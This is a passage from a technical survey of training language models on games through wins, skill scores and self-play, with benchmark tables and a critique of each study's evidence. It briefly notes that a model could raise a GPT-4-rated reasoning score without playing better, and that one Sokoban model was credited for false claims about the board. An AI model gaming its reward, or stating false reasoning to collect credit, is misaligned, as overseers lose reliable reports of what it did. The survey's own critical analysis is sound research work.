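In their study of hidden-role games, Zhang and colleagues first trained a model on six games using only wins and losses as the reward. The model controlled one player, whose role changed from game to game, and untrained language models controlled the others.

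The results were mostly disappointing. In Werewolf, where villagers try to vote out hidden werewolves, the average score peaked near 0.88 and ended near 0.38. Avalon rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 over the run. One Night Werewolf, a shorter version with a single vote, ended about where it started. Deception and Spyfall, two games based on clues and questions, ended near 0.50, with averages of 0.48 and 0.40.

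Zhang and colleagues see the clearest success in Secret Hitler, where players elect governments and pass policies that give evidence about hidden teams. The model's win rate averaged about 0.61 over the run and ended at about 0.63. The closeness of these figures suggests that the model was winning at nearly this rate for most of the run, so the high win rate may not show that training improved its play.

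The swings in Werewolf may also be partly due to chance. Outside Avalon, the reported peaks and final scores all match whole numbers of wins out of eight (0.88 is seven wins and 0.38 is three). If each point covers only eight games, a player that always wins half the time would score 0.88 or more in about one step out of 28. The curves are good evidence that training produced no steady improvement, but they only weakly support the idea that the model found a strong strategy and then lost it.

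### Scoring narrower skills

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the game result with scores for separate skills. In the skill they call *social reading*, the model read part of a game's transcript and named each player's hidden team in Avalon, or the werewolves in Werewolf. The program has the true roles, so it can check the answer immediately. The table shows accuracy early and late in training.

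| Model | Avalon | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Unfinished | 0.29 → 0.38 |

The paper plots a DeepSeek curve for Avalon but calls it a placeholder until a stable run finishes, so the curve isn't evidence yet. In early DeepSeek runs, the model got better at spotting one team and worse at spotting the other. A similar problem makes the other Avalon figures less impressive than they look. Good players are always in the majority, so calling everyone good in a five-player game would score 0.60.

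Better evidence comes from following the model's guesses through a game. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in Avalon fell from 0.58 at the first mission to 0.41 at the third, even though more evidence was available by then. After training, its accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.80 between the same missions. Learning only the answer format, or a fixed guess about how many players are evil, would not produce this pattern. Accuracy also improved in all four repeated runs on Werewolf, by 15 to 36 percentage points.

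*Social influence* means changing what other players do. In one test, the other players voted on a proposed Avalon team, read a message from the trained model and voted again, which isolates the effect of the message. Over training, the vote went the intended way 11 to 21 points more often with all five models. In a second test, the model tried to direct votes away from a werewolf and towards a target of its choice. The gains were less consistent, at 29 points for DeepSeek-7B, 12 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2 to 6 for the other three.

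Trying to influence other players in Werewolf can backfire if a model hasn't worked out their roles, because persuading them to suspect the wrong player helps the other side. In a separate experiment with no training, Zhang and colleagues changed only the instructions to models playing the good side. Qwen3-4B won 21 percent of games with ordinary instructions, 12 percent when told to plan how to influence others, and 34 percent when told to work out the roles first and then plan its influence.

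A model can still learn a skill from wins and losses when the result depends mainly on one decision. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four Avalon roles, again scoring only whether the model's side won. Results were noisy for three roles, but the Assassin improved steadily. If the evil team loses the missions, the Assassin can still win by naming Merlin, a player on the good team who knows who is evil. The trained Assassin wrote much shorter messages, often just agreeing with others, and relied on this final guess. This is a legitimate strategy, but human players might soon notice someone who never offers an opinion.

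### Training a whole side at once

In the largest experiment, one model controlled every player on the same side, with each player seeing only its own information. The score was

$$R = \lambda_{\text{read}}R_{\text{read}} + \lambda_{\text{inf}}R_{\text{inf}} + \lambda_{\text{aux}}R_{\text{aux}} - \text{penalties},$$

where the $\lambda$s are weights, $R_{\text{read}}$ and $R_{\text{inf}}$ measure reading and influence, and $R_{\text{aux}}$ rewards useful events during the game. The penalties are for invalid answers and for revealing secret information in public. Each game still had a single score, but it now measured several things besides the result.

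Zhang and colleagues left wins out of the score and used the win rate as a test. The win rate rose from about 25 to nearly 100 percent in six-player Werewolf, from 10 to at least 95 percent in nine-player Werewolf, and from almost zero to between 65 and 75 percent in Avalon. These gains are far larger than any from the plain win-or-loss scores.

However, the test is less independent of the score than it sounds. The villagers win by voting out all the werewolves, and the score rewards voting out a werewolf, so it already rewards most of the steps toward a win. Controlling the whole side is also a big change from controlling one player, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the better score.

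When one model plays all the good players and a different model plays the werewolves, the good players could also learn to recognise each other by their shared writing style. They could then trust whoever sounds familiar without deducing anything from claims and votes. Placing one trained player among teammates run by other models would test this.

Raters also compared complete nine-player games from before and after training, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose from 1.21 to 2.38 for strategic correctness and from 1.54 to 2.70 for influence and coordination. The average rating for how human the play seemed rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, which was not statistically significant. In 74 matched pairs of games, the trained model got the higher overall rating 42 times and the lower one 7 times, but its average overall rating was only 2.52.

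It isn't clear how many of the raters were people. The paper attributes all 178 ratings to invited human participants, but it also describes a check that excludes games with Qwen3.7-Plus as an opponent because that model is from the same family as "the evaluator". This suggests that a language model rated the 74 pairs, which would leave 30 human ratings. Until Zhang and colleagues clarify this, it is safer not to treat the ratings as human judgments.

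### New opponents and new games

The trained Werewolf team also played 100 games against each of nine other models. It won 96 percent against Qwen3-4B, 94 percent against the much stronger Qwen3.7-Max and 72 percent against Kimi-K2.5, its worst result. This is good evidence that the team had not just learned one opponent's weaknesses. The comparison doesn't include the untrained team's results against the same opponents, which would show how much training improved the win rate. The results also don't rule out that the team recognized werewolves by their writing style, which could work against any werewolf that writes differently from the team's own players.

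Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report results in *Divide-Fuse-Conquer* that can be used to separate the two kinds of gain. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 18 text games, including Connect Four, poker and negotiation, using the model itself as the opponent. In the 14 two-player games, they tested the trained model against the original model and against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. The totals below add up their results for each game, with about 280 games per row.

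| Match | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model against its starting version | 153 | 62 | 65 |
| Starting version against Claude 3.5 | 45 | 27 | 208 |
| Trained model against Claude 3.5 | 99 | 29 | 151 |

Training more than doubled the number of wins against an opponent the model had not trained with, so much of the improvement carried over. But results against the starting version did not reliably predict results against Claude. In Connect Four with a hidden board, the trained model beat its starting version 19 to 1 but lost to Claude 14 to 5, with one draw. Its perfect record on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked disks, is weak evidence of strategy because the puzzle always starts in the same position, so one memorised solution is enough.

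The same work shows that training on many games together is hard. When the games were too different, training became unstable, and the model tended to keep improving at easy games but not at hard ones. Training on one game at a time failed for some games because the model never won them. The model improved at some of these after similar games were added to the training set, much as easier graphs helped with the star-graph task.

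As a remedy, *Divide-Fuse-Conquer* sorted the games into four groups, according to whether the starting position varied and whether the untrained model ever won. The researchers trained a separate model on each group, then combined the models one at a time by averaging their parameters, with more training after each step. They also randomly discarded half of the losing games, which prevented early collapse in poker and the Tower of Hanoi. Half of the losses remained, so this is consistent with the finding by Carrino and colleagues that small models need negative advantages.

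A trained model may face new games even when its opponents stay the same. *PLAYPEN* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on seven dialogue games, most of them cooperative, such as describing a word without using certain other words, and then tested it on new rounds of those games and on eight games it had not trained on. For GRPO, the model played eight complete games from each starting prompt, taking both roles. For SFT, it imitated successful games played by a variety of models. Each score below is the share of games that followed the rules multiplied by the average quality of play in those games, on a scale from 0 to 100.

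| Model and training | New rounds of the training games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 19.4 | 24.6 |
| 8B, SFT | 40.1 | 22.5 |
| 8B, GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 |
| 8B, SFT then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 |
| 70B, none | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| 70B, SFT | 53.6 | 54.4 |

With the small model, imitation worked much better on the familiar games, and only training that included GRPO helped on new ones. About two thirds of GRPO's gain on new games came from following the rules more often. The model played 67 percent of these games validly, up from 55 percent, and the quality of its valid games rose from 45 to 50. On the familiar games, the whole gain came from better play.

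Horst and colleagues conclude that GRPO generalises where SFT overfits. The larger model's results complicate this conclusion, because SFT improved that model on both kinds of games, and they lacked the resources to train it with GRPO. It is also unclear why adding GRPO after SFT erased most of the small model's gains on familiar games. The model answered without writing out its reasoning first, and every turn in a game received the same score, so GRPO might work better with written reasoning and separate scores for each turn.

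### Frontier models in unfamiliar games

The strongest models of late 2026 are far better at unfamiliar games than any of these small trained models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When it launched in March 2026, every frontier model tested scored below 1 percent (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100 percent on the adapted setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

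The standard setup carries only the model's written notes from one move to the next, while the adapted setup also keeps its hidden reasoning. At the lowest reasoning setting above none, keeping this reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.5 to 98 percent with no further training. Multi-step GRPO omits the reasoning from earlier moves because it shows the model only the current state at each move.

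GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. It kept notes on positions, rules and planned sequences of moves in a compact code of its own. These notes were much closer to a working plan than to general advice about strategy. However, the games are deterministic and have no opponent, so they don't test bluffing, persuasion or unpredictable play.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but the details of the training are not public. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complains that outsiders know little about how the system works and calls the robustness of its world models the key question. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore say whether whole-game scores, or GRPO in particular, contributed much to these results.

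Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 percent, and that all the winning solutions are open source. ARC Prize (2026) describes the team's entry at the competition's midpoint as a small open model that treated each game as an interactive programming problem and played by writing and running Python.

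## Training by self-play

Whole-game training needs an opponent of suitable strength, because the model learns nothing from a group of games that are all wins or all losses. In self-play, the model plays against itself or a recent copy, so the opponent gets stronger as the model does.

### An opponent of equal strength

In a game without draws, a model playing an equally strong opponent wins about half the time, so few groups have scores that are all equal. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The table shows the percentage of games each model won, with the self-play model playing a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier.

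| Training step | Fixed opponent | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0 | 52.3 |
| 128 | 37.5 | 51.7 |
| 384 | 62.5 | 50.9 |

At step 16, the model had no wins against Gemini to learn from, while self-play already gave it an even mix of wins and losses.

A win rate near one half doesn't show that the model is improving. A rock-paper-scissors model that mostly plays Rock will learn from its own games to play Paper, then Scissors, then Rock again, while winning about half its games throughout. The changing opponent also makes a move's score harder to interpret, because a move that beats the current copy may lose to a later one. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) identifies this as a major obstacle to judging a model's reasoning in games with several players.

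Draws can bring back the problem of equal scores. For example, two good players always draw at Tic-Tac-Toe. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four models by self-play on the three games used in SPIRAL. Over 200 steps, the share of draws rose from 7–13 percent to 25–31 percent. On a much larger set of games, it stayed at 3–15 percent.

The two sides may also have unequal chances of winning. Suppose the first player wins 70 percent of games and there are no draws. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A baseline shared by both roles is 0, so every win gets an advantage of +1. With separate baselines, a win gets +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second. The shared baseline therefore makes individual updates noisier.

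### When the two roles cancel

When a model plays itself in a zero-sum game, its average score across both sides is always zero, however well it plays, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Self-play therefore has to train each side separately, treating the other side's moves as fixed. Nie and colleagues prove that one way of combining the two sides removes the learning signal.

Suppose the model writes two strategies, and a program scores each in both roles, Row and Column. A strategy that scores $r$ as Row scores $-r$ as Column. All four scores go into one group, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.447.

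| Output | Role | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strategy | Row | 0.6 | +1.34 |
| First strategy | Column | −0.6 | −1.34 |
| Second strategy | Row | 0.2 | +0.45 |
| Second strategy | Column | −0.2 | −0.45 |

The update raises the probability of the first strategy by some amount because of its score as Row, and lowers it by the same amount because of its score as Column. The same happens to the second strategy. In general, each score appears in the group together with its negative, so the mean is exactly zero, and output $y_k$ contributes

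$$\frac{r_k}{\sigma}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)+\frac{-r_k}{\sigma}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)=0.$$

This holds for every group of any size, not just on average, so only the KL penalty remains.

Putting the two roles in separate groups doesn't help if both groups contain the same outputs. In the example, one strategy would get +1 as Row and −1 as Column, and the other would get −1 as Row and +1 as Column, so each strategy's values still cancel.

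The theorem doesn't apply when the two players produce different text. In a turn-based game, the winner's and loser's moves are separate outputs, so the update can make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Nie and colleagues also exclude systems that use separate copies of the policy or treat the two roles' groups asymmetrically. They report no self-play run of their own. The four self-play systems described below all train on turn-based play, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

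### Separate baselines for each role

SPIRAL uses Tic-Tac-Toe, a negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with three cards and one round of betting. One model plays both sides, and the prompt states its role. At the end, each player scores 1, 0 or −1. For each game $G$ and role $p$, the algorithm keeps a running average of the scores and subtracts it from each new score $R_p$:

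$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p}+0.05\,R_p,\qquad A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}.$$

Every move the player made in that game gets the advantage $A_{G,p}$.

SPIRAL uses a form of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, rather than GRPO. Its baseline is a running average that carries over from one training step to the next, unlike GRPO's group mean. A run of identical results can therefore still produce an update, as long as those results differ from the running average. Like Dr. GRPO, SPIRAL doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by the length of the output.

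Without the role baselines, the model's reasoning text shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and it began giving bare answers such as "bet". Its accuracy on maths benchmarks fell from 35 to 12 percent. The paper gives inconsistent figures for when this collapse began: about 100, 150 and 200 steps. With the role baselines, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates, but this explanation seems incomplete because the extra noise looks small. Late in the main run, the first player won 62 percent of self-play games and the second won 38 percent. At that imbalance, separate baselines reduce the average squared advantage by only about 6 percent. The imbalance may have been larger in individual games or in the run that collapsed.

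### Giving credit to turns and to reasoning

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) adapted GRPO to self-play in *MARSHAL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, which could already reason at length, on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, and both score a point for each card played correctly.

Each group contains results from only one role. A turn's advantage is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the game, minus the group's average of these sums. Suppose a player earns one point on the first turn and one on the third of four turns. The sums are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and if the group's average is 1, the advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1. The fourth turn gets a negative advantage even if nothing better was possible, because the baseline doesn't depend on how many points are still available. The method still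 assigns credit more precisely than a single advantage for the whole game.

The difference was clearest in Hanabi, which gives points during play. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the model scored 54 on Mini Hanabi with MARSHAL's method and 25 with SPIRAL's. The two methods did about equally well on Kuhn poker, at 40 and 42.

When Yuan and colleagues removed the separation by role, the model trained only on Kuhn poker became much worse at a larger poker game, but the model trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe became better at Tic-Tac-Toe when it moved first. Neither model collapsed, so the collapse in SPIRAL probably also depended on other parts of its setup.

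Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, changed the credit according to how the model reasons. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on SPIRAL's three games and had GPT-4 rate the reasoning in a sample of the games. The new advantage is

$$A_{\text{new}}=A_{\text{game}}\cdot\varphi+0.2\,\psi.$$

The rating $\varphi$ runs from 0 for reasoning specific to the game ("King beats Queen") to 1 for general methods such as calculating expected values. The other rating, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts as the game goes on.

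Because $\varphi$ multiplies the game advantage, a loss with an advantage of −1 keeps its full penalty when the reasoning is general and gets no penalty when the reasoning is tied to the game. $\varphi$ therefore makes the result count for more when the reasoning is general, which encourages general reasoning only if such reasoning tends to win. The second term directly rewards text that GPT-4 rates well, and a model could learn to produce such text without playing any better.

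### Generating new games

Li and colleagues increased the number of games instead. In GameSmith, GPT-5 writes the rules and code for a new two-player game, while fixed code handles scoring and hidden information. A second model writes its own implementation from the same rules, and the system rejects the game if the two implementations ever produce different results. This process produced 26 new games. Together with SPIRAL's three games and their variations, these make 336 versions.

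With so many versions, a running average for each game and role rarely has enough recent results to be useful. Li and colleagues therefore play each sampled version five times and combine two estimates of the expected score. For a given rollout, one estimate is the average $\bar y$ of the $K$ other results for the same game and role. The other is a prediction $m$ from the game's rules and size, based on earlier results across all the games. The baseline is

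$$b=\frac{K\bar y+4m}{K+4}.$$

When $K$ is 4, the average of the other four results and the prediction have equal weight. If the average is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3 and a win gets an advantage of 0.7. The method, called CRAB, also subtracts half of a simple estimate of how good the player's position was before each move.

To test the baseline, Li and colleagues froze a partly trained model and measured the squared error of each estimate. The error was 0.240 for the average of the other results, 0.129 for the prediction and 0.096 for the combination. GRPO's group mean works like the average of the other results, so plain GRPO with small groups would probably also benefit from information about similar games.

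### Whether the models play better

Of the four systems, MARSHAL had the strongest test opponents. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average results per game, moving first and then second, before and after training on all three games. Board game results range from −1 to 1, and poker results are in chips. Training did not include Connect Four or Leduc poker, which is similar to Kuhn poker but larger.

| Game and opponent | Before training | After training |
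|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe, search with 100 simulations | 0.40, −0.63 | 0.54, −0.42 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe, search with 1,000 simulations | −0.37, −0.69 | −0.30, −0.45 |
| Kuhn poker, equilibrium player | −0.15, −0.14 | −0.11, −0.14 |
| Connect Four, search with 10 simulations | −0.46, −0.91 | −0.42, −0.78 |
| Connect Four, search with 100 simulations | −0.90, −1.00 | −0.87, −0.98 |
| Leduc poker, near-equilibrium player | −0.63, −0.69 | −0.48, −0.49 |

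The model improved on the unseen games but still played them badly. The 28.7 percent improvement in the paper's abstract is for Leduc, where the model went from losing about 0.66 chips per game to losing 0.49. In Connect Four, it still lost most of its games to a search with only ten simulations.

In Kuhn poker, the gain is too small to distinguish from luck. A player wins or loses at least one chip in every game, so over 1,000 games, chance could easily change the average by 0.03 or 0.04 chips per game. Perfect play against this opponent would average −0.06 chips per game when moving first and +0.06 when moving second, so the trained model was still making outright mistakes.

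None of these papers reports exploitability, and results against an equilibrium opponent are not a substitute. For example, a first player in Kuhn poker who always bets with the King and never with the Jack can do as well against an equilibrium opponent as a perfect player would, but an observant opponent would exploit this strategy by folding the Queen to every bet. Measuring exploitability in Kuhn poker would take little compute, because the two players face only 12 different decisions between them. It only requires sampling the model's answer to each decision many times, estimating its betting probabilities and calculating the best reply.

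Training against a fixed opponent gave worse results on new games than self-play. Yuan and colleagues trained one model on Tic-Tac-Toe against the 100-simulation search. It did better than the self-play model against that search but worse in Connect Four. A model trained on Kuhn poker against the equilibrium player lost every game of Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four. Yuan and colleagues call this a collapse of strategy, but invalid answers would give the same result.

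Invalid answers also make SPIRAL's gains harder to interpret. Its untrained base model won 17.5 percent of Tic-Tac-Toe games and 21.5 percent of Kuhn poker games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5 and 31.3 percent. At the start of training, self-play games lasted 1.7 moves on average, which suggests many ended with an invalid move.

An instruction-tuned model is therefore a fairer comparison. Its win rate against Gemini across the three training games was 49 percent, compared with 47 percent for the self-play model. The self-play model did better on three unseen games, Snake, a bluffing game and Pig Dice (in which players decide when to stop rolling), winning 72 percent compared with the instruction-tuned model's 66 percent.

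Tests on larger versions of the training games give better evidence that SPIRAL taught the model more than the answer format. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with SFT on 25,000 winning games by Qwen3-32B, which should also teach the model to give valid answers. On 5 × 5 Tic-Tac-Toe, five-card Kuhn poker and a negotiation with eight resources, the self-play model won an average of 36 percent of games, compared with 18 percent after SFT and 11 percent without training.

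Li and colleagues tested their models against Qwen3-4B-Instruct in best-of-three series on 54 new versions of familiar games. GameSmith's model won 39.7 percent of series after SFT and 42.5 percent after self-play, so it was still weaker than Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The comparison model, trained on SPIRAL's three games, won 33.5 percent after self-play. It lost a quarter of its grid games through illegal moves or overlong answers, so part of its deficit was not due to weaker strategy.

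### From games to mathematics

Much of the interest in self-play comes from the claim that it teaches reasoning that is useful outside games. The table shows SPIRAL's results for Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4 |
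| Kuhn poker, self-play | 43.4 |
| SFT on 25,000 games | 39.7 |
| SFT on 52,000 games | 39.7 |
| Three games, self-play | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths problems | 46.0 |
| Maths problems, then self-play | 47.9 |

The gain of about 10 points is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three random seeds, and self-play again averaged 44.5 percent and SFT 39.6, each with a spread of about half a point. The gain was similar for Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 2 points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 1.4 points for a DeepSeek model that had already trained extensively on reasoning.

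*Spurious Rewards* found that random scores can also raise a Qwen model's maths results. Liu and colleagues reply that training against a random player led to collapse, and that fixed opponents brought no comparable gains. These controls show that reinforcement learning on a game isn't enough by itself. But they don't settle the objection, because good moves still win more often against a random player, so playing one is different from training on random scores.

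Answer length is another possible explanation. The model used about 4,100 tokens of reasoning per move at the start of training and 1,600 by step 128. A model that learns to finish its answers can do better on a benchmark without reasoning any better. SPIRAL doesn't separate this effect from better reasoning, but MARSHAL shows that it can be large in games. When Yuan and colleagues removed the part of the training score that favours short answers, overlong answers ended 20 percent of Mini Hanabi games instead of 10, and the game score fell from 50 to 38. Results in Tic-Tac-Toe barely changed.

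Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to look for the same kinds of reasoning in games and mathematics. They found case-by-case analysis in 72 percent of the late poker games they examined and 71 percent of the maths solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78 and 28 percent. A typical poker example compares losing one chip by folding a Jack with losing two by calling. Shared reasoning patterns are a plausible route for transfer, but the similar frequencies of case analysis don't show that the model learned it from poker, since it is common in mathematics anyway.

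MARSHAL's gains were smaller when the model worked alone than when copies of it worked together. Alone, its average over seven benchmarks rose from 60.7 to 62.8 percent, and its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 39.4 to 34.8. The average rose by 3.5 points when copies debated and by 3.0 points when they cooperated. The paper's largest gain, 10 points on the AIME competition, is three extra questions out of 30. In debates on the science questions, the rate of problems such as formatting errors and repetition fell by about 7 points, and the rate of failures such as ignoring the other side's argument fell by 11.5 points. Better formatting therefore explains some of the gain, but probably not all.

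STRATAGEM's results are harder to compare. Its model's score rose from 10 to 20 percent on the 2024 AIME and from 50 to 60 percent on another competition, the AMC. When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL, it scored 45 percent on the AMC, below the untrained model. Liu and colleagues had reported that SPIRAL raised the score from 42 to 62 percent, so STRATAGEM's advantage over SPIRAL may depend on a weak rerun. Five human raters also found STRATAGEM's reasoning in games more general and better developed, but its training score rewarded those same qualities. The main results don't include win rates.

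GameSmith has the most informative controls, because it compares games with ordinary reasoning problems. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 benchmarks, a different set from SPIRAL's. All the SFT data came from Qwen3-32B.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| SFT on generated games, with the reasoning removed | 28.8 |
| SFT on ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8 |
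| SFT on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| SFT on generated games | 62.5 |
| SFT on generated games, then self-play with SPIRAL's baselines | 62.7 |
| SFT on generated games, then self-play with CRAB | 64.9 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model's reasoning, and it hardly mattered whether that reasoning was about games. The version without reasoning is a poor control for format, because it taught the model to answer immediately, which made the model worse than before training. With the amount of SFT data fixed, increasing the variety of games from 4 families to 23 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5 percent.

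Self-play with CRAB added 2.4 points to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 2.8 to Qwen3-8B-Base, 0.9 to a Mistral model and 0.3 to a GLM model. The two smallest gains are uncertain because Li and colleagues chose among several checkpoints from each self-play run but used only the final one from each SFT run. But every checkpoint they tested for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than the model before self-play.

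## Tests of whether the written reasoning depends on the game position

GRPO rewards the reasoning text along with the move, so a model's win rate can rise even if its reasoning doesn't respond to the position. Several studies have therefore checked whether the text changes with the position and whether altering the text changes the move.

### RAGEN and the Echo Trap

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used PPO and GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks: WebShop, Frozen Lake, Sokoban and a bandit task. In this version of Frozen Lake, only a third of moves go in the intended direction. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In the bandit task, the model chooses between two options named Dragon and Phoenix. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15. Dragon gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise,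 so its average reward is higher, but it usually gives less than Phoenix.

Scores on the bandit task and Sokoban rose and then collapsed. The collapse came sooner with GRPO than with PPO. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable than PPO, perhaps because slipping makes a position's value hard for PPO's critic to predict.

*RAGEN* calls this failure the *Echo Trap*. Training reinforces phrases that happened to earn good scores until the model repeats them in nearly every answer. Before training, the model compared what dragons and phoenixes symbolise. By step 150, its answers were all close to "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" and gave no reason.

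The spread of scores within groups often fell before the average score did. In the PPO run on Frozen Lake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and the average collapsed at step 90. The gradient usually spiked later, and runs rarely recovered from the spike.

A falling spread is not always a bad sign. In the PPO run on the bandit task, the spread was lowest around step 70, but the average score kept improving until step 120. Phoenix always gives the same reward, so the spread is zero whenever a whole group chooses it. The repetitive bandit answers are also weak evidence of poor reasoning, because Dragon is always the better option and a model that has learned this doesn't need to justify the choice again.

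### Whether reasoning helped the trained models

*RAGEN* also compared models trained to reason before acting with models trained to answer immediately. The bandit models trained on options named after two professions, then faced options named after two new ones. In the reversed version, the risky-sounding profession had the safe payoff. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Training task | Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
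|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | New professions | 100 | 81 |
| Bandit | New professions, payoffs reversed | 68 | 56 |
| Sokoban | New puzzles | 21 | 21 |
| Sokoban | Same rules, new symbols for the board | 19 | 26 |
| Sokoban | Larger boards with two boxes | 2 | 3 |
| Sokoban | Frozen Lake | 20 | 20 |

Reasoning helped on the bandit task, where the names carry information, but not on Sokoban. The Sokoban model's reasoning also shrank, from 307 tokens per answer to 90 over 200 training steps. A model trained with SFT on a search program's moves, with no reasoning text, solved 75 percent of the puzzles. A model therefore loses little by dropping written reasoning on puzzles of this size.

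One published Sokoban game shows how a model can get credit for false reasoning. The player stands directly below the box, with walls on both sides. The model writes that it has reached the target and needs to push the target to the right, then answers "Right, Right, Up". The wall blocks both moves to the right, and the move up happens to push the box next to the target. The model solves the puzzle two turns later, so the false statements get credit along with the winning push.

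*RAGEN* concludes that models trained only on task success may learn shallow strategies or invent facts about the board, and that scores need to take the reasoning into account. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because the main experiments did not score the quality of reasoning.

### Separating variety from dependence on the position

Researchers often monitor reasoning during training by its entropy, which is high when the model's outputs vary a lot. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, point out that a model can write varied text that has nothing to do with the prompt. They call this *template collapse* and describe it with a standard identity from information theory:

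$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X).$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, which includes the position, and $Z$ is the reasoning. $H(Z)$ is the total variety of the reasoning across all prompts, and $H(Z\mid X)$ is the variety that remains when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. The difference, $I(X;Z)$, is the *mutual information*, which measures how much can be inferred about the prompt from the reasoning.

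Suppose a game has two equally common positions, A and B, and the model picks at random from the sentences listed for each. The table gives the three quantities in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

| Type of reasoning | Sentences in A | Sentences in B | $H(Z)$ | $I(X;Z)$ | $H(Z\mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied and specific | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Template collapse | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
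| Compressed | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Complete collapse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models have the same $H(Z\mid X)$ because their sentences are equally varied within each position, but of the two, only the first writes sentences that identify the position. The compressed model always writes the same sentence in a given position, so its $H(Z\mid X)$ is zero. Someone monitoring only $H(Z\mid X)$ could mistake this for a collapse, even though the position can be identified perfectly from the model's reasoning.

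### The retrieval test

Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly for long texts, because there are far too many possible texts. *RAGEN-2* estimates it by asking whether one can tell which prompt produced a given piece of reasoning:

1. Take the $P$ prompts in a training batch and the $G$ reasoning texts sampled for each.
2. For every text, use the model to calculate how probable that text would be after each of the $P$ prompts.
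3. Guess that the text came from the prompt that makes it most probable.
4. Count the share of correct guesses.

If the reasoning is the same for every position, guesses about which of the $P$ prompts produced a text are right about one time in $P$, or 12.5 percent of the time with eight prompts. The test needs no second model or new samples. A finer version takes the difference between the text's log-probability after its own prompt and its log-probability under an equal mixture of all the prompts, then divides it by the text's length.

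In an ordinary training run, this measure fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Monitoring only entropy and score would not have revealed the early decline.

A high result on these tests doesn't show that the reasoning is good. A model could pass by copying the board into its answer and then writing the same generic advice every time. It could also pass while describing a box in the wrong place, as long as its mistakes differed between positions. In later turns, the prompt includes the model's earlier reasoning, so the new reasoning may match its prompt only because it continues the same phrases.

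### The proposed cause

*RAGEN-2* explains template collapse by the relative strength of two parts of the update. One comes from the scores. The other comes from the KL penalty and from an *entropy bonus*, a term that rewards the model for keeping its outputs varied. The argument runs as follows:

1. When the rollouts for a position have similar scores, their advantages are small.
2. Small advantages produce a weak gradient from the scores.
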